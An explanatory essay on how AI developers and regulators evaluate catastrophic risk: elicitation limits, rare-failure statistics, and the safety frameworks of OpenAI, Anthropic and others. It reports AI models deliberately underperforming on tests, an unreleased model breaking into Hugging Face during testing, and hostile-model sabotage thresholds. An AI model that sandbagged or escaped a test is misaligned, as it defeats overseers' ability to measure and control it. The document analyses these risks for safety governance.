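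The comparison with other open models was biased against gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not retrain its rivals' models and so underestimated what an attacker could do with them. That makes the conclusion about marginal risk more convincing. But marginal risk can't be the only test, because a developer can always argue that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of such releases could bring open models to High without any single large increase.

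### What METR's review changed

OpenAI asked outside experts to check the method before the release. One of them was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model. Its nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over what METR published, and METR removed one passage about differences between the draft and final papers at OpenAI's request.

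METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By its count, OpenAI fully carried out eight, including five of the urgent ones, and partly addressed the sixth urgent one. Several of the 17 concerned ProtocolQA, the test on published lab protocols. By METR's account, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on OpenAI's three other biology tests, so the claim that such models were below High depended heavily on ProtocolQA, which has only 108 questions. An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. It also added the training data on faulty protocols and a new test using unpublished protocols, on which o3 fell short of the experts as well.

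OpenAI turned down a recommendation to generate several attempts in every test and select the best. It had tried this elicitation technique in part and expected little further gain.

The urgent recommendation that OpenAI only partly addressed was to state clearly what would lead it to classify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them with METR. This is a serious weakness because every model beat one expert baseline on the practical-knowledge test and none beat the other, so outsiders can't check the conclusion without knowing which baseline counts.

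OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider an attacker who builds on a biology start-up's legitimate research. The start-up might retrain the model at great expense and then publish the result, so the attacker could start from a much more capable model without paying for the retraining.

### Why a failed test proves so little

A model that solves a task has shown that it can, but a failure may come from a broken tool, too little time or a lack of effort rather than a lack of ability. A test therefore gives a lower bound on ability, whereas a worst-case rule needs an upper bound. OpenAI's study aimed to find the upper limit, but OpenAI notes that its hacking results are probably lower bounds because better elicitation could raise them substantially.

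Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe the problem mathematically. They put dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that a model fails every test above its true level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which the model passes a test, so it can be too low but never too high. If the tests have the same sensitivity *r* all along the scale, the chance that they miss a model that is a distance *d* past a danger threshold is e^(−*rd*). With a sensitivity of 1, evaluators would miss a model one unit past the threshold 37% of the time, and a model three units past it 5% of the time. With weak tests, evaluators therefore detect the danger later, when the model is well past the threshold.

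Real tests can also be wrong in the other direction, as the early version of ProtocolQA was. Even an accurate score is only a lower bound on how well a model can do the test. A model may answer written questions about laboratory work very well and still be of little use to a novice in the lab.

Weak elicitation is the most common reason a model's score is too low. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 records of test runs and found problems such as refusals and faulty tool use, either of which can make a model fail a task it could otherwise do. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of academic evaluations, says that a claim about capability that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It also cites work by METR in which, on certain tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model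 version.

Evaluators also limit how much computing a model can use on each task, usually by capping the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when the cap on hacking tasks rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of task that the leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours of skilled human work to about 14. Models needed a budget of at least 30 million tokens to complete one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra computing than older ones, so a fixed cap also makes progress look slower than it is.

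More compute doesn't always help. On a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual compute budget. In OpenAI's study, having gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and taking the most common answer didn't raise its score any further. That may have been gpt-oss's real limit, since AISI notes that until recently many models stopped improving early however much compute they could use. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) cautions that scores can also level off because of how a test is designed. For example, taking the most common answer wouldn't help a model that needed to run an experiment and correct its mistakes.

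The results of even a thorough test go out of date. Wallace and colleagues list several things that could make gpt-oss more capable than their tests showed, including better software for dividing work among agents and further training on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out. Computing also keeps getting cheaper, so more attackers will be able to afford amounts of it that now seem extravagant. A developer of an open-weight model therefore has to leave enough margin for such gains before release.

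All of this assumes that the model is trying. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". If a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, its score doesn't reflect its ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that evaluators can't rule this out by watching behaviour alone, because a model that can draw every distinction its evaluators can is able to behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability. Anyone who infers from behaviour that a model is too weak to be dangerous is therefore assuming that it cooperated.

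A more discerning evaluator may still catch the deception, and researchers can look for evidence inside the model. For example, the same work predicts that slightly scrambling a model's weights should make it return to the answers it was hiding. If that prediction is correct, evaluators would have a check that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers sometimes report that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. This is literally true of almost any model, since a test never gives a firm upper bound on what a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. If developers had to apply a safeguard whenever they could not rule out the capability it guards against, almost every model would need every safeguard.

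In practice, evaluators rule out a capability when a model clearly fails at something an attacker would need, despite strong elicitation. When they say they "cannot rule out" a capability, they mean that they no longer have such a failure to point to, not that anyone has shown the model to be dangerous. In 2025, o3 scored below experts on ProtocolQA. If it had passed that test and the new one on unpublished protocols, OpenAI would have lost its best evidence that the model was too weak, even though nobody would have observed a novice doing better with its help.

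The difference matters because models have become very good at tests. On AISI's written questions, experts score 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. AISI reports that leading models have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in biology and are close behind in chemistry. It adds that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give. When evaluators can't rule out that a model is dangerous, it may therefore be very dangerous or only good at exams.

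The phrase "cannot rule out" also gives no probability, and whether it applies depends partly on how good the tests are. A developer whose tests are too easy will soon be unable to rule anything out, and one that fails to draw out a model's full abilities may rule out far too much. Being unable to rule out a danger is a sensible reason to add safeguards while someone devises a harder test, but it is weak evidence that an attack has become likely.

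### The arithmetic of rare failures

Evaluators also need to know how often a model does something harmful, such as answering a request it should refuse or taking an unauthorised action. A model that never does so in testing may still do so once deployed.

Suppose a model completes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.001, the chance of this result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, and at a higher rate the chance would be even lower. Evaluators can therefore take about 0.001 as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. (A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of tests.) Over ten million tasks, a rate of 0.001 would produce about 10,000 failures. The real number might be zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the upper bound to one failure in ten million tasks, evaluators would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

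Public sets of harmful prompts are far smaller than that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight of them, the largest with 2,100 prompts. If a model passes all 2,100, the upper bound on its failure rate is still about one in 700. On a set of 313 prompts, a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of passing them all.

These figures also assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the 3,000 prompts are 100 scenarios, each worded 30 ways, and the model handles every version of a scenario the same way. Evaluators then have only 100 independent tests and an upper bound of about 3%, which allows up to 300,000 failures in ten million tasks. Developers' published counts often have this problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines results including one from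 OpenAI that came from repeated attempts at a single task and one from Anthropic that counted challenges on which the model had 30 attempts each.

A random sample of prompts is also a poor guide to the ones attackers will look for. Even a small failure rate can matter in long tasks. An agent with a 0.001 chance of failing at each step has nearly a 10% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent steps. How much that matters depends on whether anyone can catch and repair the mistake. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) argues that evaluators can use a clean test record to bound the risk of a long series of tasks only if they also model the consequences of each failure.

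Researchers have found ways to learn more from each test. A prompt that yields a harmless answer when evaluators try it can still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this probability, *p*, for each prompt and convert it into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest prompts, the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt in a much larger set would be.

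86% of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for a developer who would otherwise have seen no failures. But across the main tests of the riskiest prompt, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. It also assumes that prompts after release resemble those in the test, and the attackers in the misuse experiments did not adapt to the model's replies, so it probably predicts the risk from many users better than the risk from one determined attacker.

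Another method makes failures more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling answers from a less safe version of a model, then weighting each answer by how much more or less likely the original model is to give it. With 500 samples, this can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original would usually contain no failures. The estimate can be badly wrong if the less safe version seldom fails in the ways the original does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) discusses this problem.

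OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more direct attempt to forecast expected behaviour. Researchers took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and forecast how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour would occur. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about ten.

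The results are impressive for common behaviour, but the method can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that limit could still occur almost 50 times in ten million messages. OpenAI still relies on people and programs to search for rarer failures. These searches can find extreme failures, but as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out, they don't show how probable those failures are.

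## How do AI companies set their thresholds?

AI companies set out how they will respond to test results in frontier safety policies, their published rules for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. The companies write these rules themselves and can change them. But lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

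Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 but had apparently not published it by early December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* differ from these two.

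### Five policies compared

Each company starts from a list of catastrophes and works back to what a model would have to do to cause one or help someone else cause it. The table lists one misuse threshold from each policy and the policy's version, since companies revise their policies often.

| Company and version | Example of a threshold | Assumed user | Hostile model considered? | When safeguards count | Baseline | What crossing it requires |
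|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model can "significantly help" people make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Yes, under a separate threshold for sabotage | After the threshold, when the company assesses residual risk | None stated for known weapons; the best AI models of 2023 for novel ones | Protections at least as strong as the current ones, including classifiers and vetted access |
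| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known biological or chemical threats | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Yes, mainly when the company chooses safeguards | After the threshold, when the company decides on release | Tools available in 2021 | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before release |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model's help with such weapons results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Attackers with low to medium resources | Yes, under separate thresholds for undermining human control | After the threshold, in a safety case | Harm expected without the model | An approved safety case before general release |
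| Meta, February 2025 | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Depends on the scenario | No | Partly in the threshold itself | What attackers could do without the model | A halt to development |
| xAI, August 2025 | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted queries | Someone seeking dangerous information | Partly, through a test of honesty | In the threshold itself | None | Better safeguards before release |

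The assumed users are malicious but not all-powerful. For novel weapons, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, because it considers such a team realistic. This resembles the British practice of excluding far-fetched extremes from a reasonable worst case. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic assumes much stronger adversaries and recommends that developers guard against users backed by the most capable states and against their own staff, including the chief executive.

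Anthropic's threshold for hostile models covers AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly, "if directed toward this goal", carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic assumes hostility when deciding whether precautions are necessary, so nobody has to show that the model has such a goal before the threshold applies. When Anthropic judges whether the precautions are enough, it considers how likely hostility is, and evidence that the model lacks such a goal can count alongside restricted permissions and monitoring.

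OpenAI has no equivalent threshold. Its Research Categories, which it studies but hasn't yet given full thresholds, include the abilities to act for long periods without human direction, to underperform deliberately in tests and to undermine safeguards. If a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI plans to find a way of testing that overcomes this, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. That is sensible because a failed test gives only a lower bound, though OpenAI doesn't explain how anyone would work out the upper one.

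The choice of baseline can decide whether a company's models ever reach its threshold. Suppose five releases in a row each raise a novice's chance of making a weapon by two percentage points. The fifth model adds two points over the fourth, but the novice's chance is now ten points higher than before the first release. OpenAI compares models with the tools available in 2021, so it would count all ten points. Under Meta's wording, the fifth model would probably not "uniquely enable" anything, since the fourth was nearly as good.

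Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, so it depends on how likely the harm is. Strictly speaking, the company can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold without some idea of how many attackers there are and how often they would succeed. In practice, it relies on capability tests, as the other companies do, and sets an alert level below the point of concern.

xAI's threshold is the odd one out, because it measures how often a model with its safeguards in place gives a forbidden answer. Anyone can check a figure of 1 in 20, which is a real advantage over words such as "meaningful". But the figure is not very protective against an attacker who keeps rewording a request, since 60 independent attempts at those odds would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The threshold also reveals nothing about how dangerous the answer would be.

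### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets thresholds in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A field qualifies only if AI could plausibly lead to severe harm that people could not already cause with existing tools. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and evaluators must be able to measure the relevant ability.

The last condition is understandable, since no one can enforce a threshold without a way to test for it. But it means a danger can be missing from the list because it is hard to measure, rather than because it is small. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the Research Categories in 2025, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. It removed persuasion from the framework altogether, saying that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm.

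A model reaches *High* if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and *Critical* if it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model can help novices create known threats. A Critical model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a High model can, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

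For self-improvement, OpenAI compares a model's effect on research with conditions in 2024. A High model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A Critical model either does research better than any human scientist or produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks instead of twenty), sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the first a leading indicator and the second a lagging one. Several months at that speed would amount to more than a year of progress at the 2024 rate, all of which would have happened before anyone could confirm it.

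OpenAI first tests what a model can do with its refusals removed and with strong elicitation. The company sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance. If a model exceeds one, the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that also reviewed gpt-oss, can declare that the model has reached the threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study. The group can also consider how reliable the tests are.

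If the model is rated High, OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff list the ways the planned release could lead to such harm, match each to a safeguard, and report how well the safeguard works and what risk remains. They need separate arguments for malicious users and for a hostile model. For a hostile model, they might argue that it can't act alone, that tests have found very little sign of deception, or that it has no channel for doing damage. The advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

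OpenAI describes this second stage as evaluating "the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur", so its policy relies less on worst-case assumptions than the capability thresholds suggest. It uses a worst-case assumption to decide whether a model needs the extra scrutiny, then judges the likelihood of severe harm to decide whether it can release the model.

That judgement isn't tied to a number, so two advisers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the risk is sufficiently small. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, raises this objection about the safeguards against misuse, though it approves of their general direction. It also calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and warns that a model could help hackers enormously before it "automates" anything.

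The same critique, however, treats biological and cyber misuse of hosted models as a relatively minor worry, because people will probably notice small attacks before large ones occur, and the developer can then withdraw the model. This is plausible for hacking, where criminals attack constantly and victims usually find out, but less reassuring for biology, where the first successful attack could be catastrophic.

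### A threshold that arrived before its rules

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for High models before release, and for Critical models during development as well. It doesn't set a standard for the Critical safeguards. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had specified one, and expected to update the framework before its models reached that level.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the company's Astra model was Critical in cybersecurity and that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026). It had delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections, which it described at some length. But it judged them by the general test it already used for High models, and had published no Critical standard that outsiders could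 have compared them with.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI promised to extend its framework so that safeguards would cover training as well as deployment. One reason was that an unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. When safeguards depend on estimated capability, an underestimate leaves a model with less protection than its actual capability requires.

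Parts of a replacement have since appeared. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, an aspiration, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release. The separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company's practices meet legal requirements and keeps the Preparedness Framework as their foundation.

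### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic began with a stricter rule. Its first policy, in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The policy was also unusually specific about testing. For example, it required Anthropic to leave a sixfold margin for further scaling between the models it tested and the danger level. A year later, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left basic elicitation techniques out of some evaluations, and in one field had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. It concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk. It resolved to track compliance better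 but also made the policy more flexible.

From October 2024, Anthropic used the term ASL only for a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined which set a model needed. It replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because it had found that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or be much stricter than the real threat justified. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer believed the level of ability it had chosen was dangerous enough to require them.

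Anthropic loosened its safety commitments twice in 2025. In March, it dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It reasoned that a weapons catastrophe would require many people to have access to a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to give them that access than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

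These are reasonable arguments, and a company that never revised its rules in response to experience would be managing risk badly. But the revisions also left outsiders with fewer fixed standards for checking the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in its May 2025 version, still contained the central commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

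### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic (2026) ended that promise in Version 3, announced on 24 February. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations if its competitors do not.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic accepted that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

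Another reason is that the thresholds had become hard to apply. Earlier in February, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was increasingly difficult to establish and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It decided to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Doing the required work anyway is the cautious response when a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and version 3 extends this approach to the rest of the policy.

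Anthropic's rewritten research threshold is still not easy to apply. A model now meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The company also meets it if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, provided that automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

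"Double" here means two years of ordinary progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power for training grows threefold and better methods make that power three times as effective, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double speed would then bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. Doubling the pace of progress is also different from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the effort may not bring twice the progress.

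Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools are speeding up research enormously but progress would otherwise have slowed, so that the overall rate stays the same. Anthropic excludes this case because the trend might continue. The company says that the start of dramatic self-improvement "has proven difficult to operationalize".

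The next difficulty came in November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold on the basis of "what we expect from future models". One day earlier, it had published its view that its newest model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Still, a capability threshold does not give a clear, automatic signal when it is crossed.

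Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic gave a personal defence of the new policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had even warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

This is a fair account of the text, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A promise to pause is most useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause, such as serious competition. If Anthropic can withdraw the promise at that point, the promise was never worth much. Every developer can also use the same reasoning to refuse to stop because the others won't, even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped.

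Anthropic's best reply is that a promise it would probably break is worth less than an honest account of the risks. It also remains free to pause, as it made explicit in April. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The announcement shows that a company can hold back without a rule requiring it to. It is weaker evidence about what the company would do if holding back threatened its survival, which is the case the old promise was meant to cover.

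### Risk Reports and the weighing of benefits

In place of the promise, Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the company describes what its models can do and how they behave, what safeguards it has, and how much risk remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

That last requirement, the risk-benefit determination, lets a model with considerable residual risk go ahead if Anthropic concludes that the world gains more than it loses. This is a significant change, because under the old policy no amount of benefit could make up for an unacceptable risk. In decision-theory terms, the company has moved from a fixed limit towards expected value, though without the numbers that an expected-value calculation needs.

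The company's stake in a release could also bias this comparison, and the policy includes some safeguards. Anthropic must show its staff a full or lightly redacted report, and at least 200 of them must see the complete text. It may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shares oversight of the company with the board, can demand an outside review.

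Otherwise, an outside review is required only if a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and omits so much that the public can't judge the conclusions. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see almost everything, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can embarrass the company but can't stop a release. In most cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision.

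Anthropic also publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists goals that it describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments. One was to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The company set the goal in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, after comparing the system's findings with those from nearly five months of bounties on its biological filters.

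This goal was specific enough that the company could have failed to meet it, so it is more informative than a general promise to improve. It also helps with rare failures, because a system that searches harder than hundreds of outsiders should find more of the prompts that cause them. However, Anthropic set the goal, chose the comparison and judged the result itself.

### How outsiders have scored the policies

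*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which gave OpenAI only partial credit for its definition of severe harm, assesses twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. The total score is a percentage, and 100% would mean that a policy fully met the standard.

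The twelve policies scored between 8% and 35%, with Anthropic's the highest. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Nearly all of the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for risks that nobody had yet thought of.

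The missing numbers matter most for worst-case rules. The phrase "sufficiently minimised" doesn't state how much risk is tolerable, and an airline regulator would not accept it as a description of how often wings fail. Without a stated tolerance, a company can show that a model is dangerous in the wrong hands and that its safeguards help, but nobody can tell whether they help enough.

The percentages rate companies' written policies rather than their safety, so a company could raise its score by writing commitments that it later ignored or withdrew. Anthropic's 35% was for a policy that still included the promise to pause. The assessors would probably give version 3 more credit for analysing residual risk and less for its commitments, but it is hard to guess whether the overall score would rise or fall.

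### When a rival goes first

A strict policy can still let a company loosen its safeguards when a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker protections. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

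If a rival releases a model that can help novices make biological weapons and has hardly any filters, attackers will probably use that model. OpenAI could then relax some filters that obstruct legitimate biologists without adding much danger. The case for relaxing them is less clear if the rival's model is somewhat weaker or available to only a few customers, because OpenAI's relaxed model would then offer attackers something they didn't already have. The clause should not apply in those situations.

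If every developer followed this rule, none could start a race to the bottom, because each would have to stay more protective than the competitor it cited. A single developer with no such rule could still lead the others to lower their protections to just above its own level. The condition about overall risk is the main safeguard against that, and it relies on OpenAI's own estimate of how much attackers would gain.

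Rivals can also influence the decision less visibly, because the Safety Advisory Group routinely considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI therefore uses a baseline fixed in 2021 to decide whether a model is dangerous, but a baseline that changes as other companies release models helps it decide whether to release its own. The framework does not make clear when this routine comparison becomes an adjustment that OpenAI has to announce.

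Anthropic, by contrast, promises to be stricter when its competitors' progress or safety measures allow it. It will delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then at least match their protections.

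Anthropic's promises are weakest in the most likely situation, a close race in which one company is careless. The pressure to cut corners is also strongest then. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. Anthropic has also committed to adopt a competitor's better safeguard if it costs no more than it cost the competitor. That commitment holds in any situation, but it does not require Anthropic to wait.

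Anthropic may then argue that its model adds little to the danger that others already pose. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report. When Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high, the report must also compare the company's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

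Google DeepMind faced the same difficulty in the February 2025 version of its framework. It recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

None of these clauses can force a careless competitor to take more care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable but argues that companies need to slow down. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place independent evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Such a law would bind the competitors whose behaviour Anthropic cited as its reason for dropping its promise to pause.

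## What do laws require developers to assume?

Lawmakers in the EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed rules for advanced AI that apply to developers regardless of how careful they are. Each set of rules first selects models or companies by easily measured criteria, mainly training compute and annual revenue. Selected developers must then assess the risk of catastrophe, and the wording of that duty includes both the worst case and likelihood.

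In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary federal scheme that selects models by what they can do. That month, the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The department has not published the risk standard it applied.

### Compute and revenue

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents.

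New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains. The amended version follows California's definitions. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also follows them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

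The EU's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which currently means models trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's rules but not California's. The Act defines systemic risk by capability, covering models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and uses training compute as a proxy.

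SB 53's requirements depend on compute and revenue, neither of which measures how dangerous a model is. If two companies trained identical models with 2 × 10^26 operations each, the models would be equally useful to a terrorist. But if one company had revenue of $600 million and the other $400 million, only the first would have to publish a framework. A start-up that downloads an open-weight model and trains its safeguards away apparently isn't a frontier developer, because the statute's definition covers only those who have used, or intend to use, the full amount of computing power themselves.

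The thresholds will also become outdated as better training methods produce the same ability with less computing power. California's legislature acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

Even so, compute is a sensible way to decide who must run the tests. Before training starts, a company knows how much compute it plans to use, but it has to test a model to learn what the model can do. A law that applied only to models already known to be dangerous would exempt any developer that hadn't tested its models.

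### "Foreseeable and material"

Once a law covers a developer, the words that define the risk matter more than the numbers.

| Regime | Words that select a danger for scrutiny | Words about likelihood | If the risk is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, with closely similar laws in New York and Illinois | "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" | "foreseeable and material risk" | The developer must follow its own published framework |
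| EU code of practice | Tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities" | "probability and severity of harm" | The developer must not proceed until it judges the risk acceptable |
| US executive order | "advanced cyber capabilities" | None | The order does not specify |

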